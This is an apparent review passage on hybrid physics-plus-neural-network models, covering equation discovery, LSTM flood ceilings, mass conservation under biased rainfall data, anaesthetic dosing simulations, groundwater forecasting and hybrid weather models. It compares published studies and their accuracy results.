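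Bao and Kutz (2025), in *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery*, measure this effect with the Fisher information matrix, AᵀA/σ², where A holds the library's values and σ is the noise level. A small eigenvalue means the data barely constrain some combination of coefficients. The smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA is 0.68 for the wide spacing and 0.016 for the narrow one. They find that parts of a single trajectory can also differ greatly in how much information they contain.

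*Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (Strouwen, 2026) shows how the choice of experiment affects the formula. A network learned how the growth rate of microbes in a simulated bioreactor depends on their food supply. The true rate rises with food and then levels off. Strouwen used a form of symbolic regression that returns many plausible formulas instead of one. When the feeding schedule was designed to reveal the growth law, almost all of the ten best formulas had roughly the right shape. With a random schedule, the ten best formulas differed widely and none had the right shape. These results are preliminary, and the spread of formulas doesn't include uncertainty about the network itself, because they all match one trained network.

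### Keeping a network beside the formula

Some systems can't be fully described by a short formula, so the modeller keeps a network for the remainder. *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (Carli, Clement and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulator of the switch to electric trucks. The simulator contains delays and if–then rules that polynomials reproduce poorly. The method first fits the sparse terms, then freezes them and trains a network on the remaining error, and finally adjusts both together.

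They measured the balance between the two parts with a contribution ratio:

ρ = ‖network's output‖ / ‖sparse terms' output‖

The ratio settled at about 0.14, which the paper interprets as a minor correction to a mostly readable model. On the training scenarios, the error was generally below 4% of each variable's standard deviation. On three new scenarios, nine of the twelve variables had an R² above 0.97, but the worst had an error of 30%. All the data came from the simulator, so the results do not show how well the equations describe real truck markets.

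A network with a low ratio can still matter a great deal at particular moments. Carli and colleagues acknowledge that the network contributes most where the simulator switches from one rule to another. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each variable and period.

The network can also duplicate part of the formula. SINDy-style methods often penalise large coefficients, which shrinks even the correct ones and leaves part of their effect for the network to learn. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, prove that this can happen even when the library contains the whole true equation. In their example, the true equation is the sum of two uncorrelated library terms of equal size, each with a coefficient of 1. With one choice of penalties, the formula gives each term a coefficient of 0.8 and the network adds 0.1 of each. Everything the network has learned then belongs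 in the formula, even though the contribution ratio is only 0.125.

Carli and colleagues' method carries this risk because it penalises coefficients in the first stage and then gives the network the same variables. An auditor can check for it by regressing the network's output on the library terms. If these terms explain much of the output, the modeller should move them into the formula and refit.

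Richter and Kilbertus instead penalise any correlation between the network's output and the library terms during training. They tested this on a pendulum with some forces missing from the library. On a score that reaches 1 when the formula has exactly the right terms, their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.61 for a hybrid that penalised only the network's size. But their method's squared error on ordinary test trajectories was about twelve times the other hybrid's. The benefit shrank when noise was heavy or when the missing forces closely resembled library terms.

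### Why a short formula is not yet a law

A short formula can fit the data accurately and still be wrong. For the patient who always matches insulin to carbohydrate, a single insulin term fits the records as well as the correct rule, which has two terms. A method that penalizes extra terms would therefore reject the correct rule and could choose a formula in which insulin raises glucose.

A formula also inherits any ambiguity in the network it describes. If unmeasured storage leaves a learned outflow curve 50 mm too far to the right, regression returns 0.05S − 2.5 instead of 0.05S, and a hydrologist might mistake the constant for a real threshold. But a formula can also show when the network is compensating for an error in the physical term. If the network's output is a multiple of that term, the modeller can combine the two.

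Brunton and colleagues compare the problem to the difference between Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws, since only the laws could be used to predict what would happen if something disturbed the planets. Before calling a formula a law, a modeller should therefore check that separate datasets give the same terms and similar coefficients, and then test a case where the rival formulas give different predictions. In the population example, one measurement at x = 0.1 would be enough, because the true equation predicts growth at a rate of 0.095, while the formula with the spurious constant predicts a decline at a rate of 0.166.

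## What built-in physics costs and gains in accuracy

Building physical equations into a network rules out some forecasts it could otherwise make. This improves accuracy if those forecasts would have been wrong, and reduces it if the equations are wrong or the measurements don't satisfy them. Which effect is larger depends on the conditions, so the model with the best score on ordinary test data can be a poor choice for predicting a record flood or the response to an unusual dose.

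### Ordinary years and new rivers

Built-in physics rarely makes a good network more accurate on rivers with long records when the test years resemble the training years. In the US and British comparisons, sensible hybrids scored at most a few hundredths of NSE below a plain LSTM. They scored well above the physical models inside them, which raises the question of where the extra accuracy comes from.

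Poudel and Steinschneider tested this on 531 US basins. They trained hybrids on 425 of the basins with data from 1990 to 2005, then tested them on the same basins in the 1980s and on the 106 basins they had held out. In half of the hybrids, a simple feed-forward network read 30 fixed attributes of each basin and gave it one permanent set of HBV parameters. In the others, an LSTM also read a year of daily weather, so its parameters could differ between stretches of the training record, although each basin had a single set in the test. Each network controlled either one copy of HBV or 16 copies whose flows the hybrid averaged. The table gives median NSE:

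| Hybrid | Known basins, other years | New basins |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, one HBV | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| LSTM, one HBV | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Simple network, 16 HBVs | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LSTM, 16 HBVs | 0.71 | 0.62 |

With one copy of HBV, using weather data as input raised the score by 0.04 to 0.05. With 16 copies, the weather data made no real difference, but averaging the copies raised the simple network's score by 0.08 to 0.09. Poudel and Steinschneider compare this averaging to a random forest, which combines many weak models into a strong one, and say it is unclear whether the better forecasts reflect better physics.

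The simple network has a simpler design than the LSTM but is larger. Its three layers of 2,048 units imply about 9 million weights, compared with fewer than 5 million for the LSTM. Its advantage is that each basin's parameters stay constant over time. The experiment did not cover hybrids whose parameters change every day.

Poudel and Steinschneider then changed what the networks knew about each basin. They replaced the 30 attributes with latitude and longitude, or shuffled the attributes so that each basin received another basin's list. These are the median scores with 16 copies of HBV, with the simple network first and the LSTM second:

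| Information about the basin | Known basins, other years | New basins |
|---|---|---|
| Its own 30 attributes | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.63 and 0.62 |
| Latitude and longitude only | 0.64 and 0.60 | 0.62 and 0.62 |
| Another basin's 30 attributes | 0.68 and 0.69 | 0.47 and 0.42 |

The networks therefore seem to use the attributes mainly to identify known basins and to locate new ones. In known basins, even an incorrect list of attributes worked better than the correct location.

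A basin's parameters may thus reflect its neighbours more than its own soil or forest, so lowering the forest-cover attribute would not reliably predict the effect of logging. Poudel and Steinschneider caution that similar scores do not prove that the networks use the inputs in the same way. They chose the new basins at random from the same country, so most of these probably had close neighbours in the training set. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would work on another continent.

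In ordinary conditions, the plain LSTM is therefore slightly more accurate than the hybrid, and hybrids mainly benefit people who already rely on a physical model and want better forecasts from it. Poudel and Steinschneider cite work by Feng and colleagues in which hybrids also performed about as well as LSTMs in basins without flow records.

### The LSTM's ceiling

A standard LSTM has a highest possible forecast, whatever the rain. Its last layer computes

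ŷ = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where the weights w and the constant b are fixed after training. Each hidden value h is the product of an output gate between 0 and 1 and a tanh between −1 and 1, so it also stays between −1 and 1. The forecast is largest when every hidden value has the same sign as its weight, which gives

ŷ < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

With three hidden values, weights of 2, −1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.3, the limit is 0.3 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.3 in standardised units. If the training flows had a mean of 2 mm per day and a standard deviation of 4 mm per day, the network could not predict more than 2 + 4 × 4.3 = 19.2 mm per day. A reservoir with k = 20 days has no such limit. If a storm raises its storage from 100 to 500 mm, its outflow rises from 5 to 25 mm per day.

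Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, tested how much this matters in extreme floods. For each of 531 US basins, they estimated the five-year flood, the daily flow that a river has a one-in-five chance of exceeding in any year. They trained the models only on years that stayed below this flow and tested them on years that exceeded it, with a one-year gap between them. This left 9,489 years for training and 3,429 for testing. They compared an LSTM with HBV, calibrated separately for each basin, and with a hybrid of 16 HBVs in which two parameters changed daily.

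Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. The order was less clear for the 17,580 flood peaks. The LSTM had slightly smaller errors for peaks up to the 25-year flood. For larger peaks, the difference between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the variation from retraining either model with different random starting weights. Typical errors were close to 60% for peaks above the 50-year flood, so a model might predict 40 mm when the river carried 100 mm.

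The averages are similar for different reasons. The LSTM could not predict flows above a ceiling of 83.9 mm per day, and it never predicted more than 78.9. In a group of very wet basins in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better on floods beyond the 100-year level. Seven of the ten basins with the largest errors in that group had floods above the LSTM's ceiling. A single network has the same ceiling for all its basins, so the wettest rivers are the most likely to reach it.

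The hybrid's errors came from its equations and its rainfall data. In the dry central United States, where short, intense storms can run straight off the surface, the LSTM did better than the hybrid. HBV sends all water through a store, which delays and flattens the peak. The network could partly correct this by changing the daily parameter β, but in the heaviest storms β reached the limit of its permitted range. In two Oregon floods, more water left the basin than the gauges recorded as rain. Either the rain data were too low or the water came from melting snow that HBV did not simulate.

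Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that leaving the largest floods out of the training data, which nobody would do in practice, lowered the LSTM's ceiling. However, a later study, *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025), suggests that including large floods does not remove the problem. An LSTM trained on Swiss catchments with extremes included had a ceiling of 73 mm per day, although the training data included a flow of 183 mm. Such flows are so rare that underestimating them adds little to the average training error.

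Baste and colleagues then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with storms expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the storms grew, the LSTM turned a smaller share of the rain into river flow. This is physically implausible, because saturated soil cannot absorb a larger share of a bigger storm. The hybrid they compared it with did not behave this way.

The ceiling was only part of the explanation. In one-day storms, the gates kept new rain out of memory cells that still had room. If an input gate closes to 0.02, a storm can add at most 0.02 to that cell, however much rain falls. A larger network or more varied training data reduced the problem but did not reliably solve it. The experiment changed only the rain, not the temperature or sunshine that would accompany such a storm, and there were no real floods to check the hybrid's predictions against.

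The LSTM is therefore at least as good as a hybrid for floods that occur every decade or two, and better in dry regions. A hybrid whose physical model has a path for fast runoff is safer when an engineer needs to plan for flows near or above the LSTM's ceiling. An auditor with access to the output weights can calculate this ceiling in minutes and compare it with the largest flow users care about.

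### Rainfall data that do not balance

The Oregon floods raise the question of whether a model should conserve water when the water measurements do not balance. Hoedt and colleagues designed their mass-conserving LSTM hoping that the constraint would help networks generalise, but the hydrologist Keith Beven proposed that LSTMs may outperform physical models partly because they do not have to balance faulty data.

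Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested Beven's idea with two rainfall datasets that disagree about how much rain fell. In the eastern United States, Daymet tends to record more rain than NLDAS, and they conclude that Daymet is probably too high. They compared a plain LSTM, the mass-conserving version and the Sacramento model, a conventional physical model that they calibrated separately for each basin. The median NSE over 530 basins was:

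| Rainfall data | Plain LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Both networks did better with Daymet despite its bias, so Daymet must contain useful information about the timing or location of rain. The Sacramento model did worse with it and predicted too much flow in the east. With Daymet, the plain LSTM scored 0.12 higher than the Sacramento model but only 0.01 higher than the mass-conserving LSTM. Frame and colleagues conclude that conserving water explains only a small part of the Sacramento model's disadvantage. With Daymet, the mass-conserving LSTM also predicted total flow over ten years slightly more accurately than the plain LSTM did.

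Conservation appears to reduce accuracy more by another of their measures, mutual information, which is how much information a simulated flow gives about the measured one. With Daymet, it was 0.40 for the plain LSTM, 0.37 for the conserving one and 0.33 for the Sacramento model. The difference between the two networks is therefore 0.03 of the 0.07 gap between the plain LSTM and the Sacramento model. Because the networks also differ in other ways, such as the number of memory cells, Frame and colleagues treat the difference between them as an upper limit on the accuracy lost to conservation.

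It also matters whether the rainfall data are too high or too low. Daymet overestimated rain, and the mass-conserving LSTM can discard the excess, but it cannot add water that the gauges missed. The test therefore shows that exact conservation reduces accuracy only slightly when recorded rain is too high, but it is weak evidence about basins where the gauges miss snow or heavy rain. The British hybrids and the Oregon floods suggest that the loss of accuracy in those basins can be large.

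Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest letting the network multiply the rainfall by a factor that changes over time. A hybrid could then correct for missing rain, but its water balance would apply to the corrected rain, not the measured rain. A plain LSTM forecasts better where the gauges regularly miss water. Where the inputs are accurate or too high, a conserving network gives up little accuracy and guarantees that river flow never exceeds the water supplied.

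### Choosing a dose for an unusual patient

Physics can help more when a user has to predict the effect of an action outside the training data. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* tests this with a hybrid of the form

dx/dt = f_phys(x) + f_net(x) + [g_phys(x) + g_net(x)] × u

Here x is the state of the patient or machine and u is the intervention, such as the rate at which a drug enters the blood. The function f describes what happens without the intervention, and g describes the intervention's effect. Each has a physical part and a network that corrects it. The split keeps the drug's effect separate from changes that would have happened anyway, at least within the equation. It does not guarantee the direction of the effect, because g_net could outweigh g_phys.

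In the medical test, each model had to choose the dose of propofol, a common anaesthetic, that would bring the drug's concentration in a patient's brain closest to a target. The patients' age, weight and other characteristics came from the records of 12,155 real patients, but a detailed model based on about 1,000 people simulated their response to the drug. The hybrid contained an older and simpler model based on 24 healthy adults. The networks trained only on patients aged 60 or under with a body mass index of 30 or less.

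A pure network's doses were the most accurate for patients like those in the training data. The hybrid did best for patients who were older, heavier or both. For those who were both, the pure network did worst, behind even the simple physical model.

A test on a simulated pendulum had a similar result. The built-in equations treated a swinging cylinder as a single point of mass, so they were wrong in a known way. Both models trained on torques between 10 and 12 units. The pure network and the hybrid were about equally accurate within that range, but the hybrid stayed more accurate at torques of 12.5 to 13.5.

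The propofol test was easier for the hybrid than it may seem because its simple physical model was based on an earlier study of 24 adults aged 26 to 81. The hybrid was therefore partly using existing evidence about patients over 60, although its network had not been trained on any. This is an advantage of physical models, but it is different from predicting how a kind of patient nobody has studied will respond.

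The study also assumes that the dosing schedule is fixed in advance, whereas in real records doses usually respond to the patient's condition. The patient who always matches insulin to carbohydrate misleads a network because doses follow meals, and the study does not test whether its hybrid would avoid that error. Its results support using a hybrid to choose doses for patients or treatments outside the training range, if the physical part is based on separate evidence about the drug. Within the range that the training data covered well, adding physics made predictions somewhat less accurate for propofol.

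### Constraining the past or the forecast

Modellers can apply penalties to how a network models the past, to its forecast, or to both. In *Physical knowledge on historical data matters more than enforcing physical constraints*, Lehembre, Audigane and colleagues (2026) compared these choices on 12 groundwater wells in one French watershed. They forecast each well's water level for the next 12 months from up to five years of monthly levels, rain and evapotranspiration.

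Their equations came from Gardenia, a physical model in which water passes through a soil store and a transfer store before it reaches the groundwater. One part of the network estimates the unmeasured stores over the past months. A second part receives these estimates along with the measurements and produces the forecast. The penalty discourages stores and water levels that violate Gardenia's equations. The table shows the average error over the 12 wells for four types of recurrent network, where "two-way" networks read the record both forwards and backwards:

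| Where the physics applies | GRU | Two-way GRU | LSTM | Two-way LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| Forecast only | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Past only | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Both | 1.16 | 1.41 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

Applying the physics constraint only to the forecast made it less accurate than using no physics in three of the four networks, while constraining only the past gave the smallest error in three of them. This is probably because the equations need rainfall, and the network has rainfall data for the past but not for the coming year. From past rainfall, the network can estimate how much water is still on its way down to the well, which helps the forecast. A penalty on the forecast trains the network to satisfy equations whose main input it has to estimate.

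The network without physics also lacked the part that estimates the past stores. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the larger network. Ruling this out would require a version with both parts but no penalty.

The most accurate version was not the most interpretable. A domain expert examined the storage times that the networks had learned. The version with physics applied to both the past and the forecast best separated wells that respond within a year from wells whose levels follow a 12-year cycle. When the physics applied only to the past, the learned storage times for the slow wells were all similar, which Lehembre and colleagues consider less reliable.

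The best version of the hybrid ranked first among the forecasting methods compared on 5 of the 12 wells and second on 3. This comparison favors the hybrid, because Lehembre and colleagues chose the best version for each well by its test score, and the test covered only one year. On three wells, even the best version did worse than predicting the mean level.

Gardenia alone ranked first on two wells but had very large errors on several others. It received the actual rainfall of the test period, which the networks did not, but it had to simulate five years without correction, while the networks started from recent measured levels. Part of the hybrid's lead over Gardenia may therefore come from those measurements. A developer who adds a penalty should first try it on the past, then test a forecast penalty separately before keeping it.

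### Weather forecasting

NeuralGCM, published in 2024 by Google researchers and their collaborators, applies the hybrid approach to the whole atmosphere. It solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. The developers trained the two parts together by differentiating through the simulator, as in the HBV hybrids.

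For forecasts of one to ten days, NeuralGCM was about as accurate as the best purely learned models, so the physics brought no clear gain in ordinary weather. The larger benefit was stability. Given sea-surface temperatures, NeuralGCM could simulate the climate for decades, which purely learned weather models had not yet done convincingly. But its developers reported that it did not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Equations for air movement do not specify how clouds will behave in a much warmer world.

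Its advantage in stability has since narrowed. ACE2, a learned model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, also runs stably for decades without solving the equations of air movement. It still has some built-in physics, because it adjusts its output at every step to conserve the atmosphere's dry air and moisture. For a long simulation, a few exact constraints may provide much of the stability of a full physical solver.

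The case for built-in physics is stronger for record-breaking weather. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared the European weather centre's physical model with learned models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The physical model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models tended to predict values too close to the range in their training data, much as an LSTM underestimates record floods. This is direct evidence for a full physical model but only indirect evidence for hybrids, whose learned parts can fail in the same way. Built-in physics therefore adds little accuracy to everyday forecasts, but there is more reason to use it for long simulations and warnings of unprecedented weather.

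### Computing, data and expert time

Hybrids need extra computing to warm up their water stores. Each training example in Poudel and Steinschneider's study covered three years, but only the last year counted towards the error. A hybrid with 16 copies of HBV therefore simulates 17,520 days of water storage in total to score 365 days of flow.

A plain LSTM does not always train faster than a hybrid. In the study of extreme floods, the LSTM used 365 days of weather to predict a single day, while the hybrid used 730 days and was scored on half of them. Training time depends on such choices as well as on the physics. For weather models, the relevant comparison is often with conventional simulators, which need far more computing than NeuralGCM.

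The case for built-in physics is stronger when data are scarce. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Hydrological Rainfall-Runoff Simulation Using Machine Learning Methods* (Acuña Espinoza, 2025) explains that a physical model's built-in assumptions reduce the data needed to calibrate it. HBV can be fitted to the record of one river, and data from 24 adults were enough for a usable, though biased, model of propofol. LSTMs work best when trained on many varied basins. A hybrid with a large network also benefits from many sites, so it may need more data than its physical part would alone.

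Acuña Espinoza also warns that the same assumptions can constrain a model too much. The modeller has to decide which stores exist, how water moves between them and how far each parameter may vary, and the flood study shows that these decisions can make the model less accurate. The modeller also has to make the equations differentiable and check the numerical method.

Building physics into a model is easiest to justify for an organisation that already has a trusted physical model, few records and staff who can revise the equations when they fail. A forecasting service with hundreds of good gauges and no need for internal quantities will usually gain more accuracy for the same effort by improving its data and training a plain network.
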